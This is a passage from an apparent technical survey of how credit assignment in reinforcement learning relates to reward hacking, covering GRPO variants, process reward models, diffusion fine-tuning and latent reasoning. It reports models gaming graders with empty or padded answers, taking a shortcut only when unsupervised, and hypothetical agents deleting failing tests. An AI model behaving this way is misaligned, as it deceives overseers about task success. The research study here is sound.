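The explanation fits Island Navigation well. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, perhaps because entering either one ends the episode. Each move subtracts a point, so an agent that drowned quickly scored better than one that wandered, and GRPO reinforced drowning. The reward was correct, and an agent that reached the goal would have scored far higher. One 14-billion-parameter run learned to reach it. The drowning was therefore a failure to learn the task, and the GiGPO result there is not direct evidence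 about reward hacking.

Exploration only partly explains the results in Absent Supervisor. When nobody is watching, the shortcut saves moves and carries no observed penalty, so it earns more than the safe route, and an agent that tried both would still learn to take it. The largest model's scores suggest that it did try both. In the original environment, the shortcut carries a 30-point penalty, which the observed reward includes only when the supervisor is present, half the time. The observed and hidden rewards would therefore differ by 15 points whether an agent always took the shortcut or took it only when unwatched. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters both have this gap. But the 14-billion model's observed reward is close to the maximum of about 40, which is hard to reach without avoiding the shortcut when the supervisor is present. It had probably learned the safe route and used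 it only when watched.

Boat Race would have been a more informative test of GiGPO. Çağatan and Zhao suspect that coarse credit makes the problem worse there, because an agent that nearly completes a lap scores about the same as one that never tries. An agent that moves back and forth also keeps revisiting the same tiles, which would give GiGPO many actions to compare. But even precise credit may do little to favor laps, because the observed reward is only slightly higher for completing them than for moving back and forth. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 by moving back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task, averaged 24 on the observed reward and 48 on the hidden one.

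Other remedies did no better. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the agent's use of the shortcut but didn't prevent it, and letting the agent see its last ten moves instead of two made no difference. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the failures, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

One objection is that an agent that doesn't know the task can hardly cheat at it. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. Much of that model's failure therefore came from not knowing the goal, though even with the instruction it did far worse than the Thinking version did without it. Çağatan and Zhao did not repeat this test with trained agents.

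### Adding up scores or taking the lowest

Another way to divide credit is to use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Training software usually adds up the scores, so that each step gets credit for its own score and those of all later steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding the scores is a main cause of reward hacking with these models.

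In one example from training, the model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and six steps of solution, but got the problem wrong. The grader gave the thinking steps high scores and correctly gave the mistakes negative scores. After the scores were summed, the thinking steps had credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every solution step had negative credit. The update therefore taught the model to think and not to attempt an answer. In the calendar exercise, a grader that gives high scores to careful reading could similarly teach an agent to keep opening files without ever making an edit.

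Their alternative makes the worst step determine the credit. If the grader gives n steps the scores r₁ to rₙ, the software replaces each score with

rᵢ\* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the new scores as before. The formula gives low scores the most weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, only the lowest score survives. The worst step and every step before it then get that score as their credit, and later steps get zero. A long run of well-rated steps can no longer outweigh a bad one. In the example, with T set to 1, all nine steps had negative credit, and the first mistake had the lowest.

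The experiments compared summed and minimum-based credit by training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. Training with summed credit collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Checking some final answers against known solutions did not prevent the collapse. With minimum-based credit and no known answers, the best saved version of the model averaged 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from training only on whether final answers were right. Step-level grading also reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

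But the hacking returned around step 270, when the grader's total rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every experiment that relied on the grader alone. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. The grader scores each step without access to later ones, so its scores could not reflect that no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues prevented this by checking final answers on a tenth of the problems, which also raised the average score to 53.3.

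Better credit assignment therefore stopped the model from thinking without answering, but it only delayed a hack that exploited the grader. Verified answers prevented that later hack but couldn't keep training with summed credit from failing. In a run that used both methods but doubled the weight of the step scores, the model still began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

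### Credit up to the first mistake

In *CLIFF*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide credit more simply. They argue that once a solution has gone wrong, grading the rest of it adds little information, so a grader needs to find only the first mistake. A second language model, the teacher, solves the problem itself. If its answer is correct, it reads the student's attempts and marks where each failed attempt first goes wrong. If the teacher's answer is wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO for that problem.

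Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, as in the earlier GRPO example, so the usual advantages are +1.73 for success and −0.58 for failure. Cliff starts from these values, but replaces −0.58 with λ × 1.73 for the tokens before the first mistake, where λ is a setting. It then subtracts a constant so that the average over all tokens is zero. If all attempts are equally long and each failed one goes wrong halfway through, the advantages are:

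| Part of an attempt | Ordinary GRPO | Cliff, λ = 0 | Cliff, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt | +1.73 | +1.52 | +0.87 |
| Failed attempt, before the first mistake | −0.58 | −0.22 | +0.87 |
| Failed attempt, from the first mistake on | −0.58 | −0.79 | −1.44 |

With λ = 1, a correct beginning earns as much per token as a complete solution, so the model can gain by adding harmless steps and putting off the difficult one. Han and colleagues found signs of this. The average response was 1,959 tokens long at λ = 1, compared with 1,506 at λ = 0, and average accuracy in mathematics was lower, at 64.0% compared with 65.7%. They therefore use λ = 0, which doesn't reward a correct beginning but discourages it less than the mistake that follows. They also treat any attempt that reaches the length limit as wrong from the first token, because a model could otherwise earn credit for an endless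 series of correct statements.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 65.7% accuracy in mathematics with Cliff at λ = 0, compared with 61.7% with GRPO. When the teacher graded whole attempts without dividing the credit, accuracy reached only 62.4%, so most of the gain came from dividing the credit rather than from the teacher's judgement alone. The evidence from coding is weaker, because Cliff and whole-attempt grading both scored 24.9% with Phi-4-mini as the student and the strongest teacher, compared with 21.7% for ordinary GRPO.

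The teacher can also reject a correct answer that the student reached by faulty reasoning. In one counting problem, the student made several errors that cancelled out, so the answer checker accepted the result, but the teacher spotted the first error. A teacher reading a coding agent's commands might similarly mark the deletion of a test as the first mistake. This protection would come from a better grader, however, and Cliff would fully reinforce any hack the teacher accepted. Han and colleagues tested Cliff only on mathematics and on code written in a single turn without running it, and left agents to future work.

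### Separate discount factors for separate rewards

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) shortened the reward span by different amounts for different rewards. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Their reward punished long wrong answers less than short ones, to encourage more thought on hard problems. With enough training, the model exploited this by repeating itself to make its reasoning longer.

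They added a penalty for each token in a repeated passage and gave it its own discount factor. With γ = 0.99 per token, the penalty loses 99% of its force over about 460 tokens, so it falls mainly on the repetition and not on the reasoning that came before. The reward for correctness can keep γ = 1 and reach back to the first token. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test depended on both factors:

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition penalty | Accuracy |
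|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% |

The model scored 50.4% before reinforcement learning, so training with the shortest span for correctness made it worse. It also began to abandon approaches that did not quickly produce an answer, and the word "alternatively" appeared more often in its reasoning. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the reward reached too few of the tokens before the answer, so the model undervalued the intermediate steps. MONA compensates for a short span with an overseer's approval, which this model lacked.

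A suitable reward span therefore depends on how far back the responsible choices lie. Repetition is a local fault, so a local penalty works well. But if a hack begins in turn 3 and is rewarded in turn 20, a penalty at the end with a short span would never reach the turn that caused it. Besides refining credit, the new penalty corrected a reward that had favoured padding. The choice of discount factor only made that correction more effective.

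### A planted flaw in the reward

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports a small test in which a model that reasoned before answering found a reward hack sooner than one that answered at once. If noisy credit slowed the discovery of hacks, the model that sampled a long chain of reasoning might have found it later. The researchers used GRPO and a reward model to train two versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one that reasoned in text before answering and one that did not. The reward model scored only the answer, and they added a bonus of half a standard deviation whenever the answer contained the word "absolutely".

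| Training step | Answers with "absolutely", no reasoning | Answers with "absolutely", with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning model exploited the flaw much sooner, although it started with the lower rate and had more sampled choices in each response. By step 100, the two rates were almost equal. Any noise from the extra tokens did not prevent the exploitation. Bhaskar and colleagues do not test why the reasoning model was faster. It may have learned to plan the style of its answer, so that a small change in the plan could put the word into many different answers.

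They also looked for hacks that nobody had planted, by comparing answers before and after ordinary training with the reward model. Both models' answers grew by about 170 words. The model without reasoning added 6.8 bullet points per answer, and the reasoning model added 3.1. But self-praise, such as calling an answer comprehensive, rose by 22 percentage points in the reasoning model and 11 in the other, and closing lines that invite the user to continue the conversation rose by 23 and 18 points respectively. Reasoning seems to have changed which weaknesses the model exploited more than how much it exploited them.

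This comparison between text reasoning and no reasoning is evidence about reasoning in general, but it can't show what happens when a model does the same reasoning in vectors. Text reasoning both gives the model room to plan and increases the number of sampled choices, and the test can't separate the two effects. Latent reasoning would keep the room to plan but remove most of the sampled choices. If planning made the reasoning model faster, a latent model would probably find the flaw quickly too.

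### Which failures finer credit can fix

More precise credit can correct a failure when the model sometimes produces the intended behaviour during training and the proxy reward scores that behaviour above the unwanted one. Both conditions held when Cheng and colleagues' model learned to think without answering. The model often wrote real solutions, and the grader distinguished good steps from bad ones, but summing the step scores reinforced the wrong steps. A better way of combining the scores removed the problem.

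Dividing credit differently doesn't help if the intended behaviour never appears. If an agent finds an honest repair once in 1,000 attempts, less than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain one. The other groups have no honest repair to compare with the bad ones. The remedy is better exploration, for example through easier versions of the task or demonstrations of successful repairs.

A wrong reward is an even harder problem, because more exploration doesn't correct it. The unwatched shortcut in Absent Supervisor and the one-line "Thank you" both scored well on the proxy, so a precise method would tend to reinforce them. Deleting the failing test in the calendar exercise is another example, so developers would have to change the grader or remove the agent's access to the tests.

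Backpropagating through latent reasoning would at best address misplaced reinforcement within a turn. It would not change the reward, and it might make exploration worse because only the agent's commands would still vary at random.

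## Image generators: sampling steps as actions or as differentiable computation

Researchers have already compared sampled steps with differentiable ones in image generators. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, often in 50 steps, guided by a text prompt. Developers can treat each step as a sampled action and reinforce the steps that led to a high-scoring picture, or they can treat the whole chain as one differentiable calculation and backpropagate the reward through it. The second approach reduces the number of decisions from 50 to almost zero without changing the task length.

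This is the closest available comparison for the latent-reasoning proposal. But backpropagation also gives an image generator the derivative of the reward itself, which it would not give an agent.

### Two updates for one chain

Let c be the prompt, x_T the starting noise, x₀ the finished image and r(x₀, c) its reward. In 2023, Kevin Black and colleagues introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats the steps as actions. At each step the model predicts a slightly cleaner image and the software adds fresh noise to it, so the result is a random draw with a known probability. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, build on this method and write its gradient as

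average of [ r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

This is the policy gradient with denoising steps in place of tokens. If the finished image's reward is above average, the update moves the prediction at every step towards the noisy image sampled at that step, and otherwise moves it away. All the steps get the same credit.

Direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), which Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, treats the chain as a calculation. Its gradient is

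average of [ ∂r/∂x₀ × dx₀/dθ ]

The only random draw is the starting noise, which does not depend on θ, so no ∇log p terms remain. Backpropagation through time computes the second factor by working back through all the sampling steps. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) does the same with its AlignProp method and describes the whole chain as a single decision whose action is the finished image.

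An earlier method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), stops at a random late step, estimates the finished image directly and backpropagates the reward through that step alone. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), ReFL combines this reward with the model's original training loss, which helps keep the model from drifting too far.

DDPO receives one number from the grader for each image. DRaFT uses the gradient ∂r/∂x₀, which measures how the reward changes with each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 by 512 pixel image. DRaFT therefore needs a differentiable grader, and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) notes that this rules out binary and rule-based rewards.

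| Method | Sampled choices per episode | What the update learns from the grader | What it differentiates through |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 50 denoising steps | One number | Single steps |
| DRaFT | None after the starting noise | A derivative for every pixel value | The grader and all 50 steps |
| Text agent, calendar exercise | 10,600 tokens | One number | Single tokens |
| Latent agent, calendar exercise | 600 command tokens | One number | The reasoning before each command |

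A latent agent would resemble DRaFT in how it treats its intermediate steps, and DDPO in what it learns from the grader.

### Faster learning and collapse

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise its images' scores from a classifier that rates beauty from 1 to 10, using 45 names of common animals as prompts. They report that DRaFT maximised the rating more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. The images improved at first, but then the model collapsed and repeatedly produced nearly the same high-scoring image.

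Training improved when Clark and colleagues limited the derivatives to the last K of the 50 sampling steps, so the speed did not come from differentiating a long chain. The table shows the average score after 10,000 training steps with another grader, Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), which predicts which pictures people like.

| Steps the derivatives pass through | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.270 |
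| 1 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | 0.303 |

With the beauty classifier, too, results got worse once K exceeded 10. The gradients grew explosively as K increased, and for K above 30 their direction was almost unrelated to that of the one-step gradient. Limiting their size helped, but results with large K were still worse. Most of DRaFT's advantage over DDPO must therefore come from the derivative of the reward, which an agent would not have. The long differentiable chain, which is the part that resembles latent reasoning, made learning slower.

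In AlignProp, full backpropagation overfitted so fast that the model collapsed within two passes through the training data and drew the same image whatever the prompt. People judged the results best when Prabhudesai and colleagues chose the number of differentiated steps at random between 0 and 50 for each update. Clark and colleagues, who used different training settings, found that the full chain learned too slowly. Neither group found it best to differentiate the whole chain every time. An agent with 500 latent steps per turn would have a chain ten times as long as AlignProp's.

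Truncation also shortens the reward span, because with K = 1 the reward can directly train only the last step. Hacking still occurred, and Clark and colleagues show pictures from models trained with K = 1 that had overfitted to their graders and lost variety and realism. All the steps share the same parameters, so an update computed at the last step also changes the earlier ones. When Clark and colleagues used the trained parameters for only the last few steps, the pictures barely changed. The trained parameters had to be used for at least 10 to 20 steps to have a substantial effect.

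Unlike the hacks that MONA prevents, a picture that flatters its grader needs no early preparation.

### What reduced the overfitting

Clark and colleagues tested three remedies by training on HPSv2 and checking the results with PickScore, a grader trained on different human choices. The first two were stopping early and penalizing departures from the original model's predictions. The third was scaling down the LoRA weights, a small set of additional parameters that DRaFT trains while leaving the original ones unchanged. Multiplying the LoRA weights by a constant below 1 moves the model part of the way back to the original. This worked best, and it requires no further training.

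Undoing some of the optimisation worked better than trying to restore variety directly. The model still collapsed when Clark and colleagues randomly disabled 95% of the beauty classifier during training. Rewarding differences between pictures made them more varied, but it also made them overly stylised and lowered their beauty scores.

Clark and colleagues think hacking that appears quickly is useful because it exposes flaws in a grader that developers can then fix. They also used DRaFT to look for such flaws deliberately. They prompted the model for a mouse but rewarded it when an image classifier labelled the result a cat. The model kept the shape of a mouse but gave it a cat-like texture, which fooled the classifier.

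### Do reward gradients make hacking likelier?

A more efficient optimiser may appear to hack more because it reaches a high reward sooner. If efficiency were the only difference, the two methods should hack about equally once they reach the same reward. If access to the reward's derivative also increases hacking, backpropagation should produce worse pictures than the other method even at equal reward.

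The claim that reward backpropagation increases reward hacking comes from Zhang and colleagues, who hypothesize that ReFL and DRaFT may be "more prone to reward hacking" because they use the reward model's gradients directly. *Advantage Weighted Matching* lists the higher risk among the inevitable drawbacks of reward backpropagation. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) also cite the hypothesis in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* but do not test it.

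Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts, using ImageReward as the grader and a policy-gradient method based on DDPO. They also trained models with ReFL and DRaFT on the same prompts until the rewards levelled off. People then compared pictures for 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison. The scores below are for prompts written by real users.

| Model | ImageReward, used in training | Separate beauty score | Rank with human raters, out of five methods | Kept the original training loss | Training time |
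|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.170 | 5.783 | Not ranked | – | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 | Yes | 6.9 hours |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 | No | 8.4 hours |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 | Yes | 12.1 hours |

DRaFT and the policy gradient ended with almost equal rewards, so this is close to the comparison we need. People preferred the policy-gradient pictures. Compared with the untrained model, the policy gradient raised the beauty score and DRaFT lowered it. The difference in training time was also much smaller than the 200-fold gap Clark and colleagues reported, which makes efficiency a less likely explanation.

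Only DRaFT was compared with the policy-gradient model at a similar reward, and it was trained without the original training loss, which the policy-gradient model kept. The missing loss could explain DRaFT's worse pictures, since Zhang and colleagues' own method also produced grainier, less realistic pictures when they removed that loss. ReFL kept the loss and still produced over-detailed images full of fine noise, but its reward was about 50% higher than the policy gradient's.

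The experiment also provides little evidence about long differentiable chains, because Zhang and colleagues used a version of DRaFT that differentiates only the last step, and ReFL also differentiates only one. Any extra hacking with these methods would have to come from the reward's gradient or from other training settings. Human raters do not always favour policy gradients either. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that people preferred AlignProp's images to those from the reinforcement-learning methods they tested, including DDPO.

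### Policy gradients also hack

Image generators can exploit a grader without access to its derivative. Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from sampled tokens, with several graders. Training on a human-preference score led to oversaturated colours, and training on an object detector led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. With every grader, the model drew distorted or duplicated objects, such as extra limbs and bent tennis rackets.

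The graders were poor at detecting these faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had obvious defects. The human-preference score was higher for the clean picture in 53% of pairs, barely above chance. They then built a defect grader from about 200 example pictures, and it was right 80% of the time. When they added it to the human-preference reward, the realism score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, although the beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Better information about the intended goal reduced the hacking, as it did for the mathematics graders that Cheng and colleagues studied.

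Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute reward hacking partly to how GRPO compares attempts. Suppose four pictures earn rewards of 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.302. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the pictures' advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same advantages. GRPO therefore reinforces a meaningless difference as strongly as a real one, and over time the pictures drift towards whatever the grader slightly overrates. In their experiments, one grader led to oversaturated pictures and another to unnaturally dark ones, while the rewards kept rising.

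To reduce reward hacking, Wang, Li and colleagues have a model compare the pictures in pairs and use each picture's share of wins as its reward. They report that this substantially reduced hacking. It probably helps because a direct comparison is more reliable than two separate scores, and because counting wins ignores how large each difference is. However, a model consistently biased toward dark pictures would still reward them.

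### More precise credit without the reward's gradient

The image experiment most relevant to agents may be one that improves credit assignment but keeps the policy gradient. Standard GRPO for image generators gives every denoising step the same credit. Liu, He and Li (2026) point out in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that this ignores the difference between early steps, which settle the overall composition, and late ones, which refine the details.

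Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, estimate what each step contributed. They take the partly denoised image before and after the step, finish both without adding any more noise, and score the two results. The step's reward is the difference:

ΔRₜ = Rₜ₋₁ − Rₜ

The update compares this number with the same step's number in other attempts. There are still 10 decisions, one for each sampling step used in training. The reward span formally shrinks to one step, since no step gets credit for later gains. But each Rₜ is a forecast of the final reward, made by completing the picture, much like the simulated completions that brought back the hack in MONA's loan task, so this kind of short span cannot be expected to protect against a flawed grader.

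Deng and colleagues compared three ways to divide credit on Stable Diffusion 3.5. CoCA, the intermediate method, divides the final reward among the steps according to how similar the partly denoised images are. Each cell below gives the score on the training task, followed by the score on DeQA, a separate measure of image quality. The untrained model's DeQA score was 4.07.

| Training task | Same credit for every step | CoCA | DenseGRPO |
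|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects and positions | 0.95; 4.01 | 0.96; 3.92 | 0.97; 3.83 |
| Legible text | 0.92; 4.06 | 0.93; 4.08 | 0.95; 4.02 |
| Human preference | 23.31; 4.22 | 23.63; 4.16 | 24.64; 4.06 |

DenseGRPO had the highest task score and the lowest image quality in every row. Deng and colleagues suggest that a more precise signal helps the model learn but may also make it overfit the grader, "thereby amplifying the risk of reward hacking". They describe the hacking as slight, and other measures improved. In the human-preference task, for example, the beauty score was 6.35 with DenseGRPO, compared with 5.92 with equal credit.

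The experiment does not isolate credit assignment, because DenseGRPO also adjusts the amount of random noise at each step, and its model moved somewhat further from the original. CoCA also had higher task scores and lower quality in two of the three tasks, which makes it less likely that the noise explains the whole result. The methods also reached different task scores, so DenseGRPO may only have moved further along the same trade-off between task score and quality. A developer who trains for a fixed time would still get a more overfitted model.

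### Reward backpropagation in 2026

Recent work has made reward backpropagation more stable. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowBP, a framework for training flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models. FlowBP first generates a picture without tracking derivatives and stores every step. It then recomputes a few steps with derivatives and treats the rest as constants.

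In FlowBP, each gradient path back to the parameters multiplies at most one Jacobian between steps, compared with up to 24 for full backpropagation through the 25-step chain. In FlowBP-Bridge, a setting controls how strongly the later part of the chain can train the earlier part through this one Jacobian. The reward was highest at an intermediate value, so some credit across steps helped, but too much made the gradient unstable again.

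FlowBP-Bridge raised FLUX.1-dev's score on HPSv2.1, the reward used in training, from 0.302 to 0.412. Scores from graders not used in training also rose, with ImageReward going from 1.01 to 1.52 and UnifiedReward's rating of image quality from 3.76 to 4.11. On a test of whether pictures contained the right objects in the right places, the score rose from 63.3 to 68.8. Backpropagating the reward evidently doesn't always cause visible damage within 300 training iterations.

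The separate graders may miss the same flaws as the training grader, so that result is weaker evidence against hacking than it looks. In Hong and colleagues' test of defective pictures, ImageReward was right only 68% of the time and UnifiedReward 65%, counting ties as half. Wang, Niu and colleagues compared FlowBP only with other backpropagation methods, so their results don't show whether a policy gradient would have hacked less.

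### Which of these dangers an agent would share

The reward's derivative could be dangerous in its own right, as a simple model shows. Suppose that increasing one of a picture's 786,432 colour values by a small amount ε raises the reward by εw for some values and lowers it by εw for others. A faint pattern that shifts every value by ε in the favourable direction raises the reward by 786,432 × εw. A random pattern of the same strength typically changes it by only √786,432 × εw, or about 887 × εw. The derivative gives the best pattern directly, whereas a policy gradient must estimate it from many noisy comparisons. The real difference is smaller because Stable Diffusion works in a compressed representation and cannot draw every such pattern. Even so, a picture can score well in this way for details that no person would value.

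A coding agent's reward can't be differentiated with respect to its reasoning, even when the developer has a differentiable reward model, because the agent's sampled commands come between the two. The collapse of DRaFT and ReFL is therefore poor evidence that latent reasoning would make agents hack more.

A developer could create this danger by giving a differentiable reward model the latent vectors as input. Backpropagation would then push the reasoning directly towards vectors that the reward model scores too highly. The LessWrong proposal avoids this because it doesn't give the reward model access to the latent reasoning.

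Efficient optimisation could also be a danger for agents, and DenseGRPO suggests that more precise credit can come with more overfitting. But an image generator cannot edit its grader or delete a test. It can only hack its reward by producing pictures that a learned grader overrates, which is closer to an agent writing a flattering report for a reward model than to an agent tampering with files. Image graders also usually give fine-grained scores, so a model can learn to exploit them in small steps, whereas an agent that never tries to delete a test gets no partial reward for coming close.

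A closer image counterpart to the latent agent would sample only one denoising step, differentiate through the steps before it and use the reward as a plain number. Liu and colleagues' method, G²RPO, does part of this. It adds random noise at one randomly chosen step and makes the others deterministic, so the final reward depends more clearly on one decision. No published study appears to have combined this with backpropagation through the earlier steps and compared the reward hacking with DDPO's at equal reward.

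## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in continuous vectors

Several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models that reason in continuous vectors. Most of them add random noise to the vectors and reinforce the noisy vectors that led to right answers. Each vector is then a sampled action, like a token in text training, so the number of decisions falls only if the chain of vectors gets shorter. None of these groups backpropagated a reward through a long chain of vectors, trained an agent that works over several turns, or measured reward hacking.

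The models in these papers solve a problem or choose a chess move in a single turn, and training assigns credit for the final answer to every thought, starting with the first. The evidence is therefore about the number of decisions, since the length of the task and the span the reward covers hardly change.

### Backpropagation through six thoughts

Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, the best-known latent-reasoning method, in 2024. Each thought in Coconut is the model's last internal vector. Training starts from worked solutions in text and replaces the written steps with vectors a few at a time. The model learns to predict the remaining text, and backpropagation through time carries the error through every vector. A related method, CODI, trains the model to match the internal states of a teacher that reasons in text.

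This resembles the LessWrong proposer's main idea, backpropagating from known good answers through latent reasoning. But Coconut needs written reasoning to start from, which the proposer hoped to avoid, and its chains are very short. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computational demands of full backpropagation limited Coconut to six thoughts. It notes that developers could in principle train such a chain on a reward in the same way, but Butt and colleagues chose another method because of the technical and memory problems.

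A latent reasoner may score well without relying much on its thoughts. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) varied the number of thoughts at test time. A 1-billion-parameter CODI model still solved about 30% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with no thoughts. On the logic benchmark ProsQA, the number of thoughts made almost no difference for most methods. Cui and colleagues also added very strong noise to the reasoning just before the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K fell almost to zero for a model that reasoned in text, but a Coconut model still got about 20% right, compared with about 34% without the noise.

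CoLaR, which trains each thought to match a compressed stretch of text, depended much more on its thoughts. Backpropagation from the answer alone evidently does not force a model to use its reasoning. This is consistent with the weak training signal that Seddik and Fard found in latent systems.

### Noisy thoughts and the policy gradient

Deterministic thoughts have no scores for a policy gradient to use, so Butt and colleagues add noise. Their model first computes a soft token, which is the average of the vectors that represent words, weighted by the probability of each word coming next. The software then adds Gaussian noise about a third as large as a typical word vector. If hₜ is the soft token and h̃ₜ the noisy version that the model receives, then

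log π(h̃ₜ) = −‖h̃ₜ − hₜ‖² ÷ 2σ² + constant

where σ sets the size of the noise. After a right answer, the update moves the model's soft token towards the noisy version, and after a wrong answer it moves it away. DDPO trains an image generator's denoising steps in the same way.

Butt and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, with up to 512 steps of reasoning. Soft training and ordinary text training gave broadly similar accuracy on a single attempt, but soft training usually did better when a model had 32 attempts. For example, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the MATH dataset scored 44.5% on MATH-500 on a single attempt after soft training and 49.1% after text training. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 82.2% after soft training and 78.7% after text training.

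The best results came from training with soft tokens and then letting the model reason in ordinary text at test time. Soft training may help by doing less damage to the model's existing abilities. The advantage can't come from richer reasoning at test time, because the model no longer uses soft tokens then. When Butt and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K in text, its score on the harder MATH-500 fell from 44.4% to 20.2%. With soft training, its score was 44.7%.

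### One step of SofT-GRPO

Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, add noise to the word probabilities rather than to the vector. They argue that Gaussian noise on the vector makes it impossible to tell which word probabilities deserve the credit, because many combinations of words can produce the same vector.

1. The model assigns each word a probability p.
2. The software draws a noise value ε for each word from the Gumbel distribution, by computing −log(−log u) for a random u between 0 and 1.
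3. It adds the noise to the log-probability, which gives the word a score g′ = log p + ε.
4. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, in proportion to exp(g′/0.1).
5. The thought is the average of the three word vectors with these weights.

| Word | p | Noise ε | g′ | Weight in the thought | p after an update | Noise implied after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| check | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.51 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
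| open | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.60 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| run | 0.1 | −0.3 | −2.60 | 0.00 | 0.1 | −0.30 |

Zheng and colleagues chose Gumbel noise because the word with the highest g′ is then a random sample from the model's probabilities. Dividing the g′ values by a small number such as 0.1 keeps most thoughts close to a single word's vector.

The software stores the weights and the values of g′. During training it uses the stored weights to rebuild the same thoughts, and the current model computes new probabilities. GRPO compares how likely the stored values are under the new and old models. The log-density of the noise is the sum of −ε − exp(−ε) over the words. In the example it is −3.20 for the original noise and −3.11 for the noise implied by the new probabilities, so the likelihood ratio is exp(0.09), about 1.09. GRPO multiplies this ratio by the attempt's advantage. If the attempt succeeded,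 the update pushes the model towards changes that raise the ratio, as this one does.

SofT-GRPO beat text GRPO by an average of 0.13 percentage points on one attempt and 2.19 points on 32 attempts, using models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and training responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The version that works stays close to ordinary sampling. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the 0.1 setting to 0.25 or stopped excluding the least likely words. With Gaussian noise on the probabilities, the smallest model averaged 53.8%, compared with 61.4% for the working version.

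### Few decisions or long chains

Zheng and colleagues say they treat the noise as the action, so if the agent in the calendar exercise replaced its 10,000 reasoning tokens with 10,000 noisy thoughts, its decision count would still be 10,600.

Each decision could add more noise to the gradient than a token does. On the measure that Li and colleagues use, an even choice between two words contributes 0.5 in text training, and the same calculation for Gumbel noise gives 1. For a 90-to-10 choice, the figures are 0.18 and 1.64. Text training credits only the word the model drew, whereas SofT-GRPO credits the exact noise on every candidate, including differences that barely changed the thought.

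A developer could add noise to the agent's thoughts without increasing the number of decisions. In the framework of Schulman and colleagues, noise from a fixed distribution is an input, like the random seed of a simulation. The developer could backpropagate through the noisy thoughts, and only the commands would have scores. The calendar exercise would then have 600 decisions, and the agent's reasoning would still vary between attempts, which would answer the worry that deterministic reasoning leaves an agent with too little exploration.

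But the developer would then need to compute derivatives through the whole chain of thoughts, which takes more computation and makes training less stable. Scoring the noise avoids this because the software can feed the stored thoughts back in as fixed inputs and process every step in parallel, as it does with text. This helps to explain why SofT-GRPO can train on thousands of steps while Coconut stopped at six. So far, none of the methods described here combines few decisions with long chains of thought.

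### Three ways that training goes wrong

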